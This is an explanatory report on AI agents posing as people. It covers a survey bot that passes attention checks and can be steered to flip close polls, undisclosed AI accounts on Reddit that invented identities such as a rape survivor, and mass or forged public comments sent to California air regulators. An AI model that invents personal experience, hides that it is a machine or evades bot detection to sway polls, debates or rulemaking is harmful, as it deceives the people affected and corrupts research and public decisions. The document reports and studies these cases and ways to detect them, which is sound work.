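The different scores also don't explain everything. Peng and colleagues' twins answered more like a model with no personal information than like the people they represented. Park and colleagues found the opposite for their best twins, which agreed with the person 73% of the time and with such a model 64% of the time. Better models might explain some of this difference, but Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement.

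The choice of questions is probably more important. The General Social Survey covers religion, family and politics, which people also discuss when they tell their life story. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about situations that neither the participants' earlier answers nor published research covered. Their twins showed a well-known psychological effect in the classic experiment, which was probably described in the model's training data, but not in a new version of it. A twin of Keller might be reliable about the bypass she has fought for years, but on a new issue it might give the usual opinion of councillors like her, and readers would have no earlier statement of hers to compare it with.

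### A program that takes surveys

In the studies described so far, the researchers knew that a machine was answering. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, described a program designed to hide that a machine is answering. One part of the program reads the survey page, moves the mouse and types answers letter by letter, with typing errors and corrections. It also waits as long as a person with a given level of education might need to read each question. The other part, OpenAI's o4-mini model, chooses the answers. It works from a general prompt of about 500 words, an invented person drawn at random in proportion to census figures, and a record of that person's earlier answers.

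Surveys often contain attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option, to catch careless people and simple bots. Westwood gave the program 20 of these checks, 300 times each, and it passed all but 10 of the 6,000 trials (99.8%). One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also refused 97.7% of tasks that would be easy for a model but hard for most people, such as translating into Mandarin or quoting the US Constitution exactly.

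Westwood wanted the program only to complete each survey in a way that a reasonable researcher would accept, not to reproduce the opinions of any real person or group. Some of the answers were rather stereotyped. For example, none of the invented people under 30 owned a home. But this flaw shows up only across many respondents, because a single 27-year-old who rents is believable. An invented person also has no friends who could contradict the answers.

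Adding one sentence to the program's instructions could make it favour a party. When it was told to help the Republicans, the share of invented people choosing the Republican candidate for 2028 rose from 38% to 97%, while their stated party affiliation hardly changed. Westwood then calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents per poll would have been enough to reverse seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential election. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 per poll.

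If one candidate leads by a share $d$ in a poll of $n$ genuine respondents, the lead is $nd$ people. Slightly more than $nd$ false respondents who all choose the other candidate will reverse it. The seven polls averaged 1,599 respondents, so a lead of one point is 16 people, and a lead of three points is 48. The number of false respondents needed was small mostly because the race was close. Reversing a ten-point lead would have taken 160.

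An attacker may need many more than 16 accounts to get 16 false respondents into a particular poll. If a survey company picks 1,600 people at random from a panel of 100,000, the attacker would need to control about 1,000 of the accounts to expect 16 to be picked. Westwood acknowledges that attackers would have to create accounts and be chosen, and that panels differ. Surveys open to anyone who clicks a link are the most exposed, while those that contact people at randomly chosen addresses or phone numbers are probably immune.

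### How common are false respondents?

Methodologists objected that Westwood had shown much less than the word "existential" implied. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguished three cases that they thought the paper conflated: people who use a language model to help with their answers, programs that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and programs that maintain accounts on a survey panel without human help. Westwood had demonstrated only the second. The journal rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the reply's five writers works for the recruitment website Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

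Survey companies stressed checks on account holders' identities. CloudResearch requires government identification and a matching selfie. Phelim Bradley, the chief executive of Prolific, cited identity checks, a bot detector introduced in February 2026, and a refund of twice the cost if an AI agent gets through. These companies have an obvious interest in reassuring customers, but their argument has some force, since the ability to pass an attention check does not help an AI agent produce identification.

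*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study led by Prolific's Andrew Gordon, tried to measure how many survey respondents were machines. It collected 5,200 responses from ten platforms. Its detector flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like those of older scripted bots, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while real language-model agents outperformed humans on nearly all the quality measures. The study found that differences among human respondents affected data quality several times more than agents did.

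*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found much higher rates. Across seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people whom the researchers had verified in person. Some of the failures may come from carelessness, since people probably pay more attention in front of a researcher than at home. But carelessness would have to be very common to produce a 41% failure rate by itself.

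The lower estimate depends on a detector that outsiders can't examine. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI agents and 124 completed by people. The agents were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and one that Prolific made. Westwood declined to join the study and objected that Prolific, which funded the study, has not released the detector. Westwood has not released his program's code either, so neither side can test its tool against the other's.

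Even a reliable estimate that 1% of respondents are machines would not rule out an attack. In a poll of 1,599 people, that would be 16 false respondents. If they were run only to earn money, each answering as a different invented person, they would barely affect the result. Westwood's program favoured the Democratic candidate by 18 points without any partisan instruction, which at 1% of a sample would shift the lead by about 0.2 points. If all 16 were instructed to support the same candidate, they would shift it by a full point. Average rates mostly measure machines run for money, and an attacker would need to enter only the poll they wanted to influence.

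### Catching them

Cost used to deter people from having machines answer surveys, but it is falling. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents each take a survey 40 times. Three of them combined free software with models that run on a powerful home computer, so each survey cost only electricity. The others cost between 4 cents and $1.81 per survey, while human participants had earned £0.75 for the same one.

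Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. The three free agents always followed an instruction on the page that humans could not see. Most of the commercial agents ignored it, but Google's bot test flagged two of these on every run, and two others could be detected because they pasted in their answers. The agents' answers differed most from people's in the open text boxes.

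That doesn't mean software can identify a false respondent from a written answer, because Rilla and colleagues compared the average of many agents' answers with the human average, and two averages can be far apart while many individual answers overlap. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing AI-text detectors did little better than guessing when an agent answered as an invented person throughout. Combining behavioral signs from the whole survey worked noticeably better, although targeted instructions could hide any one of them.

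Asking respondents directly whether they are AI works better than one might expect. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), agents that browse the web often said they were AI and refused surveys intended for people. This helps against someone who casually hands a survey to an assistant, but does little against anyone who tells the program to lie, as Westwood did.

Stricter checks can also remove real people. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew Research Center study, Mercer (2026) tested three screening methods on 11,114 Americans surveyed in November 2024. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no method was reliable. Keeping only people whom Pew could match to a voter file made the results less accurate because it excluded genuine respondents.

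These identity checks don't stop a real participant from pasting in a model's answer. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes studies in which up to 45% of submissions showed clear signs of this. One respondent submitted the sentence "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". That person exists and may agree with the rest of the answer, so counting the answer is a subtler mistake than counting somebody who doesn't exist. But if many people consult the same few models, the survey will again show less disagreement than there is.

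### Polls without respondents

In spring 2026, the news site Axios cited a finding by the company Aaru that a majority of people trusted their doctors and nurses. The Straits Times' *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling* (2026) explains that Aaru had asked nobody and that the figures came from a computer simulation. Tangermann recounts in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* that Axios presented them as the views of American adults and later added a note that Aaru was an "AI simulation research firm". The finding may be true, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence of what people had said, and it was so unsurprising that readers had little reason to check it. The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne has since adopted a policy of excluding such polls, which it explains in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026).

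Other polls have been faked with no reported use of simulation. In August 2026, an unknown firm called Median Strategies admitted that it had faked two surveys. AAPOR (2026), the American pollsters' association, said that the responses were "simply made up". *Synthetic everything is warping America*, an article by the Axios journalist Neal Rothschild (2026), reports that one survey put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which David Crowley won by half a point. The other showed Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, well ahead. Bass cited it in a post as a sign of momentum, then deleted the post.

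In October, a firm called Wedgewood Polls made a similar confession. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* and other major aggregators had used Wedgewood's numbers. Neither account attributes the invented figures to a language model. A firm's name and a plausible table were enough, because the people who passed the results on never saw individual answers they could have doubted. A better imitation of voters would have made little difference to them, though it might help a forger who is asked for the raw data. FiftyPlusOne's investigation of Wedgewood's raw data led to the confession. By then, AI platforms had also used the firm's results in answers about 15 midterm races.

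## Undisclosed AI accounts in a Reddit debate forum

An invented survey respondent adds one answer to a total, but an invented person in a debate can also argue and claim a life history that makes the argument more believable. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used accounts posing as ordinary members to test how well language models could change minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) on 26 April 2025, almost six weeks after the researchers had told them about it.

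Unlike the machine versions of Dennett and the *Question Time* panellists, the accounts did not imitate real people. Members who believed the accounts wrongly thought that a human held the opinions and, in many cases, had lived through the events described.

### From post to reply

On r/changemyview, someone posts an opinion and other members try to change it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the view. If a comment makes the poster reconsider, they award it a "delta". The researchers counted these deltas for *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft they shared with the moderators.

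The researchers' software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned the rest to three conditions, balanced by topic and readability. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from that person's last 100 posts and comments. Both conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The "community aligned" condition used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on past comments that had earned deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style.

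For each post, the software generated 16 replies, which a model judged in a knockout tournament. The winning reply was posted after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

The researchers launched 34 accounts. According to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), 21 of these were shadow-banned within two weeks, so other members could no longer see their posts. The remaining 13 together posted about 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily comments.

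Counts of the comments vary. The draft mentions 1,061 posts that received a reply. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses an archive that Reddit later let the moderators release. The archive contains 1,532 comments by 33 accounts, in 1,515 threads across five forums. That is more threads than the draft's 1,061, so the two evidently don't cover the same material.

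### Deltas for machines and for people

The researchers based their results on 478 of the 1,061 posts, leaving out those that had since been deleted.

| Condition | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The human baseline is the share of members' direct replies that led to a delta anywhere in the conversation below them, which if anything overstates the humans' success. The personalised machine replies did better than 99% of individual members who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and better than 98% of those in this group who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

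Personalising the replies made no clear difference. If the three groups were about equal in size, the true gap could be anywhere between 7 points in favour of the generic replies and about 10 points in favour of the personalised ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a study of donation appeals, reports that other research on personalisation is also mixed. In its own experiments, appeals tailored to the recipient did better than generic ones, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse. A profile guessed from someone's old posts will sometimes be wrong, so on Reddit the losses from wrong profiles may have cancelled out the gains from accurate ones.

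Replies from models fine-tuned on the forum's style did worst, at 8 points below the generic replies, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04). If closer imitation were more persuasive, one would expect the opposite. But these replies came from a different set of models, and the researchers did not report whether they actually read more like members' comments. A delta also records only that someone reconsidered an opinion, so it doesn't show whether they thought the author was human.

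### Why the human baseline is a weak comparison

The researchers randomised only the three machine conditions. People chose which posts to answer, when, and how much effort to put in, while the software answered whatever it was assigned and always wrote a full argument. The median comment in the archive is 226 words long. The political scientist Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, objects that very few members would put in that much effort, so the comparison partly measures effort. The software also replied quickly, and earlier work on the forum, summarised in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017), found that early repliers succeed more often. The researchers reported that their results held after they controlled for timing.

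Munger's most serious complaint is that 583 posts, more than half of the total, were discarded. If people tended to delete discussions in which the machine had failed to persuade them, dropping those discussions would inflate its success rate. Munger thinks this could explain the entire effect. Deletions could have inflated the result a great deal, but they probably don't account for all of it. The published figures imply about 70 deltas among the 478 posts that were kept. Even if the discarded posts had produced none, the rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than twice the human baseline.

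The baseline may not be entirely human either. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) points out that the comparison assumes nobody else on the forum was using AI. Some members raised the same doubt about the posters, since AI might also have been awarding the deltas. The researchers withdrew the draft, so outsiders will probably never see an analysis that deals with these problems.

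### Nobody complained

The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that nobody suspected it. In their announcement, the moderators expected members to wonder how they could discuss fake AI accounts without breaking the forum's Rule 3, and assured them that they could do so there. A member who became suspicious during the experiment may therefore have thought that the rules forbade saying so in public. The researchers had also planned to delete any comment that mentioned its AI origin and to discard the post, which would have removed the most obvious clues.

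Still, many people clearly answered the accounts as they would answer a person, although the accounts did not write much like other members. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 93% of their comments disagreed with or corrected the poster and 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority, and that those that do rely more on personal experience than on outside sources. The comparison is rough because Jaidka and Ahmed did not code human comments from the same threads, but it suggests that an account can pass as a member without writing like a typical one, perhaps because readers expect members of a debate forum to differ.

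### What a false identity adds to an argument

Readers could judge some of the machine's comments without knowing anything about the author, such as one arguing that the term "First Nations" was never meant literally. Other comments relied on the author's supposed experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that said "I work at a domestic violence shelter, and I've seen firsthand" how talk of men against women hurts the most vulnerable. From a real shelter worker, this would be evidence, though only from one person. When a machine writes it, the experience is invented, so the reader is given a false fact as well as an argument.

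One account criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". The criticism didn't depend on the author's race, but the claim suggested that at least one Black man agreed with it, and made it harder to dismiss as prejudice. Another opposed a ban on paid surrogacy and claimed to have been a surrogate mother. Others posed as a trauma counsellor, a patient who had received poor care abroad, and a male survivor of statutory rape.

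Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the archived comments and checked a sample of 100 cases themselves. They found that 43% of the comments claimed a social, professional or personal identity. Only 4% cited formal credentials, while 65% appealed to experience. The frequent appeals to experience may reflect how people talk on the forum, but experience is also harder to check than a qualification.

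The invented identities can't all have come from the personalised condition, although The Decoder suggests that they did. If each condition produced about a third of the comments, then even if every personalised comment claimed an identity, nearly a tenth of all the comments must have come from the other two conditions and claimed one too. Personalisation determined what information the model had about the reader, and the model could invent an identity for the comment's author in any condition.

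None of the three conditions therefore isolates the effect of a false identity. Comparing deltas for comments with and without one wouldn't isolate it either, because a personal story is more likely to appear in a discussion of sexual violence than in one about the quality of Costco's chicken, and people may change their minds more readily on one subject than on the other. The released archive also doesn't record which condition or model produced each comment. To measure the effect, the researchers would have had to randomly include or omit the sentence about the shelter in otherwise identical arguments.

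The closest evidence is a simulation in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025). Language models played invented people on both sides of a discussion, and the persuader did better the more its character resembled the other character. Human readers may well respond the same way, but a model playing a sceptic has no real opinion to change and may only be reproducing what it has learned about how people are supposed to behave.

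### Whether the test needed deception

The researchers argued in their defence that "an unaware setting was necessary". People who agree to take part in an experiment, often for money, know that somebody is watching them and may be trying to persuade them, whereas a malicious operator's targets would not know either of these things. The researchers added that posters on this forum explicitly ask for arguments against their views, and that a member of the team had reviewed every comment. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it.

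The moderators replied that members had asked to debate with people and had not agreed to join an experiment or let software profile them. They called the forum "a decidedly human space" and said they would have refused permission. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same kind of persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving anyone who had not consented.

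Disclosure might have changed how people behaved. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a project that posted YouTube comments from an account openly identified as AI. Some users debated with it, but one just replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that an AI label had little or no effect on how much a chatbot shifted people's attitudes.

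But even if the researchers were right about disclosure, their argument only justifies concealing that a machine wrote the comments, not inventing a rape survivor. They could rightly reply that a malicious operator would invent one too, but they had no condition that measured the effect of doing so, so they learned almost nothing from the most offensive part of the deception. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Washington Post that high social value can sometimes justify deception in research. On that view, the weaknesses of the design are also ethical weaknesses, because they reduce the value of the research.

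The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the researchers later switched from the values-based arguments the committee had considered to personalised ones without consulting it again. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

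When the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but described the risks as minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It reached this view before most of the people affected knew they had been in an experiment. The moderators also worried about the community as a whole. The known accounts wrote about one in 500 comments, so a member who now doubted every survivor's story would nearly always be doubting a real person.

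Outside researchers were mostly hostile to the experiment. Amy Bruckman, who studies online communities at Georgia Tech, condemned it to The Atlantic, which used her words as its headline. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that there was "no question" that the experiment was unethical. One of the Zurich researchers told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats. Within days of the announcement, the team decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

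### Studies with consent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports studies that supply part of what the Reddit experiment lacked. They randomly matched consenting participants with an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that discussed something non-political. The software blocked copying and pasting so that the human persuaders couldn't paste in machine-written text. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. This makes the Zurich team's general conclusion more believable, although it doesn't confirm their figure of three to six times the human rate.

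Researchers can get consent without revealing everything beforehand. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants agreed to a conversation that might be contentious, could stop whenever they liked, and learned afterwards that their partner had been a language model. They still knew they were in a study, so this example only partly answers the Zurich team's objection.

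Other researchers have avoided deceiving anyone. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that a bot could widen a discussion even when participants knew it was AI. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) instead simulates AI agents joining 120 archived Reddit threads. The human comments used for comparison predate ChatGPT, so they are much less likely to include machine text. But nobody in an archived thread can reply to the agents or change their mind, so such a simulation can't show whether a false life story would persuade people.

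### Proof of a human

Reddit banned all the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. In May 2025 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that the site would use outside services to verify that some users were human (Gülen, 2025, *Reddit says AI bots are too good now some users must verify*). Reddit introduced a fuller policy on 25 March 2026 (PPC Land, 2026, *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*). Permitted bots now carry an "App" label, and accounts that behave suspiciously may have to pass a check.

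According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, the check uses methods such as passkeys and Face ID to confirm that a person is present without identifying them. Huffman had no plans to act against AI-written text that real people post. The Zurich accounts were only partly automated, and a researcher reviewed their text, so someone on the team could presumably have passed the check using Face ID. That would have shown Reddit that a human was behind the account, but it would not have verified personal claims such as having worked at a domestic violence shelter.

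## Comments sent to California air regulators in residents' names

In 2025, officials in California were deciding whether to steer households away from gas heaters and had invited the public to comment. Unlike the Zurich accounts on Reddit, which had invented life stories, the emails they received carried the names of real residents, some of whom later said they had not written them. The officials did not know most of the people named, so they had little to judge by except a name and a few paragraphs of text.

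### Twenty thousand emails about water heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. Households could still have bought gas appliances. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

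The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The newspaper's investigation, which Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, identifies CiviClick's client as Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant. Klink is also a partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. That connection doesn't establish who paid for the campaign, and Klink did not answer when the newspaper asked.

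The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, and the proposals went back to a committee. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* describes the vote as a decision to consider more alternatives. Klink said in a sponsored magazine article that the platform had "made the ultimate difference". Agency insiders also told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board.

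Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor threatened legal action, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting complained about costs. The rules would have passed if two of the seven members who voted against them had voted in favor, so the emails could have changed the outcome by swaying only two people. But the newspaper did not name any board member who had changed sides because of the emails.

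It is also uncertain whether AI wrote any of the emails. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that it had not, but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, was "highly skeptical" of the denial. In the sponsored article, Clevinger had explained the number of emails by saying that the company contacted more than half a million people in its database of advocates. If each email came from a different person, about 4% of those contacted responded, which is not obviously too high a rate for people who have supported campaigns before.

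Takemura reports that several emails appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address. This alone doesn't prove impersonation, since a platform could also use its own address to send letters for willing residents. Another email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. That email may have come from a confused resident or been a careless imitation.

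### What three denials can establish

The agency's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. Five answered, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

It is tempting to conclude that 60% of the emails were forged. Even if the five had been a random sample of all the senders, the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 95%. Its lower end is the share $p$ of unaware senders at which three or more denials among five answers would happen only 2.5% of the time:

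$$10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5=0.025$$

This gives a $p$ of about 14.7%, and the same calculation for three or fewer denials gives the upper end. Of 20,000 emails, between about 2,900 and 19,000 would have been sent without the person's knowledge.

The five were not a random sample, because they decided for themselves whether to answer. People who learn that someone has used their name may be eager to complain, or they may take the agency's message for a scam and delete it. The result of three denials and two confirmations fits very different totals, depending on who tends to reply:

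| People among the 172 who had not sent the message | Share of them who replied | Share of the others who replied |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (10%) | 18% | 1.3% |
| 103 (60%) | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 155 (90%) | 1.9% | 12% |

The people who replied may not be typical of the 172, so their answers show only that at least three denied sending a message and at least two confirmed sending one. Some people may also have clicked a button on a campaign page and forgotten about it. The agency was right to tell Takemura that it could draw no firm conclusion about the whole batch.

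If the agency had reached 100 randomly chosen senders by phone and 60 had denied writing, the interval would have narrowed to about 50% to 70%. Three denials are still a good reason to investigate. In February 2026, environmental and health advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the campaign, according to CleanTechnica (2026). Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 state and local officials repeated the request the following month and also sent it to three more district attorneys. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote in March 2026.

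People tended to leave out the uncertainty when they retold the story. A coalition of city and county associations told the state legislature that a consultant had used AI tools to generate 20,000 emails. It also said that "many" of the people the agency contacted had been unaware of the emails, referring to three people.

### The Bay Area emails

Evidence of forgery is stronger for a much smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. A watchdog group used a public records request to obtain 85 emails sent to board members of the Bay Area Air District through Speak4, a platform that also advertises its use of AI. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of the emails used people's names without their consent. One of those people, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." Ten emails are about 12% of the 85, but the true share could be higher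 because it is not known whether the other 75 people consented.

Sierra Club (2026) points out that the emails went privately to board members, so the supposed senders were unlikely to see them. Clewis couldn't object to the letter sent in his name because he didn't know it existed.

The Common Sense Coalition, a group organised by the business association Bay Area Council, ran the campaign. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, used lobbying disclosures to show that the oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council was then campaigning against the heater rules, but did not answer questions about how it had used the money. The payment is not clear evidence that Chevron funded the 85 emails, because the Chronicle had already reported on them by March.

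The emails' effect on the rules is unclear, as it was in Los Angeles. In the spring of 2026, staff recommended a one-year delay, and the Council claimed victory. But in *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026), Evergreen Action welcomed the board's decision on 13 May to move forward. By then the Chronicle had published its findings, so the board members at least had reason to doubt the emails.

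### Help, disguise and forgery

People who complain about "AI comments" may have any of three acts in mind, and they are not equally bad.

A campaign can help a willing resident write a letter. Environmental groups do this too. Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* invites supporters to send a letter in favour of the rules the Council opposed. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications for possible grounds of objection and drafts the letter. If a resident reads the draft, agrees with it and sends it, the letter expresses the resident's own opinion in borrowed wording. Such help can matter a great deal to someone who has a disability or writes English poorly.

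A campaign can also vary the wording of its letters to hide that they have one source. Suppose 5,000 residents agree to oppose a rule. If they all send the same letter, officials can see that an organisation wrote it and that each resident did little more than click. If software words each letter differently, officials may believe that 5,000 people wrote their own. Nobody's name has been misused, and the count of opponents is correct, but officials are misled about how much effort people made and therefore about how strongly they feel.

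Using someone's name without consent is much worse, because Clewis may not oppose the rules at all. It is equally wrong whether a machine, a lobbyist or a template supplied the words. But consent can be hard to establish, both legally and in practice, because someone who ticked a box on a marketing site months ago may have technically agreed to let a company send letters for them.

The three acts need different evidence. An AI-text detector could in principle detect the AI's help, and perhaps the disguise, but not the forgery, because a forger could copy a paragraph that a human wrote.

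### How repeated wording gave away the 2017 comments

Forgers used people's names on a far larger scale before language models could write convincing letters. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received about 22 million. The New York attorney general's report *Fake Comments* (2021) concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by broadband companies, had produced more than 8.5 million of them using real people's names. Marketing firms were supposed to recruit supporters with offers such as gift cards, but several fabricated people's consent. A 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

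Much of this was easy to notice. The Pew Research Center found in 2017 that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts accounted for 38% of all submissions. The data scientist Jeff Kao reported a less obvious pattern that year in *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked*. About 1.3 million comments came from one template in which software had swapped synonyms, so that one letter had "individual citizens" where another had "people like me". A template with twelve slots and four choices for each can produce 4¹² different letters, or almost 17 million. But they all make the same points in the same order, and Kao's software could group them by meaning.

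Repeated text showed which comments had a common source, but it did not prove fraud, since people who willingly send a form letter also produce identical text. Investigators could then contact some of the people named on the matching comments and ask whether they had agreed to them.

A language model can vary the order, length, tone and arguments of the comments as well as the synonyms, which makes this grouping much harder. Suppose 1,000 of 40,000 comments are forged, and about 3% of people reply to inquiries, as in Los Angeles. If the forged comments share a template, investigators can limit their inquiries to the people in that group and can expect one denial for every 34 inquiries. If they resemble all the other comments, investigators have to choose people at random and can expect one denial for every 1,380.

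Varied text also affects how officials read the comments. They can treat thousands of copies as a single letter with a list of supporters, but they have to read thousands of different letters separately. Better machine writing therefore matters more for hiding the connection between the letters than for making any one of them believable. Officials who have never met Clewis would probably have believed even a clumsy letter in his name, but 20,000 identical letters would have aroused suspicion.

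Other evidence can remain, such as comments' arrival times, the addresses they came from, and the platform's own records. On nine occasions in 2017, the commission received more than 75,000 comments in the same second. The South Coast campaign came to light through public records and Klink's own publicity. Nobody has published an analysis of how much the wording of those emails varied, so it isn't known whether a search for templates would have found them.

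Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested machine-written comments on a real government website in 2019 and described the test in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*. He fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on past comments about Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. He then had a program submit 1,001 generated comments on Idaho's proposal to make some recipients work. The generated comments made up 55% of the 1,810 received. People who tried to sort a sample into human and machine comments were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments, so the test did not measure whether they would have influenced the decision.

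### Arguments or heads

One response is that it should not matter who wrote the comments or how many there were, because an agency is supposed to weigh arguments rather than count supporters. The Federal Communications Commission took this position when it repealed net neutrality in December 2017, saying it had not relied on the masses of near-identical comments that merely expressed support or opposition. On this view, 20,000 emails saying that heat pumps cost too much carry the same weight as one email that says so with good evidence.

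This seems right for technical questions. Whether electric heaters would overload the power grid doesn't depend on how many people say so, and a machine might explain the problem as well as an engineer. If an agency consistently ignored the number of comments, campaigns would also have less reason to forge them.

But the South Coast board's elected and appointed members can reasonably want to know how many residents object to a rule that would affect their homes. Some arguments also depend on who makes them, as the false shelter worker's did on Reddit. A homeowner's statement that a heat pump would require $8,000 of rewiring is evidence only if the homeowner and the old wiring exist. And Clewis would still have been wronged if the board had ignored the emails.

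Judging comments only by their arguments also does little to reduce how much staff must read. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Senator Christopher Cabaldon asked colleagues to imagine a city of fewer than 10,000 people receiving 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting. Staff could safely infer that many of the comments did not come from residents, but they would still have to find the ones that did.

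### Asking the sender to confirm

The cheapest remedy is to send each commenter a link and accept the comment only after someone clicks it. Replies to emails exposed forgery in North Carolina, where CiviClick had sent mass emails supporting a gas pipeline. According to Takemura, two county commissioners answered emails they thought were from constituents and learned that the constituents knew nothing about them.

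People are much more likely to confirm a comment if they have just sent it and know that a confirmation request is coming. The South Coast agency wrote to people after the comments had arrived, and 97% did not answer. At that rate, if the agency had discarded every comment without a reply, it would have kept about 580 of 20,000 and lost many genuine ones. The 2017 net neutrality site could verify email addresses but did not do so consistently. Pew found that only 3% of comments had definitely gone through the check.

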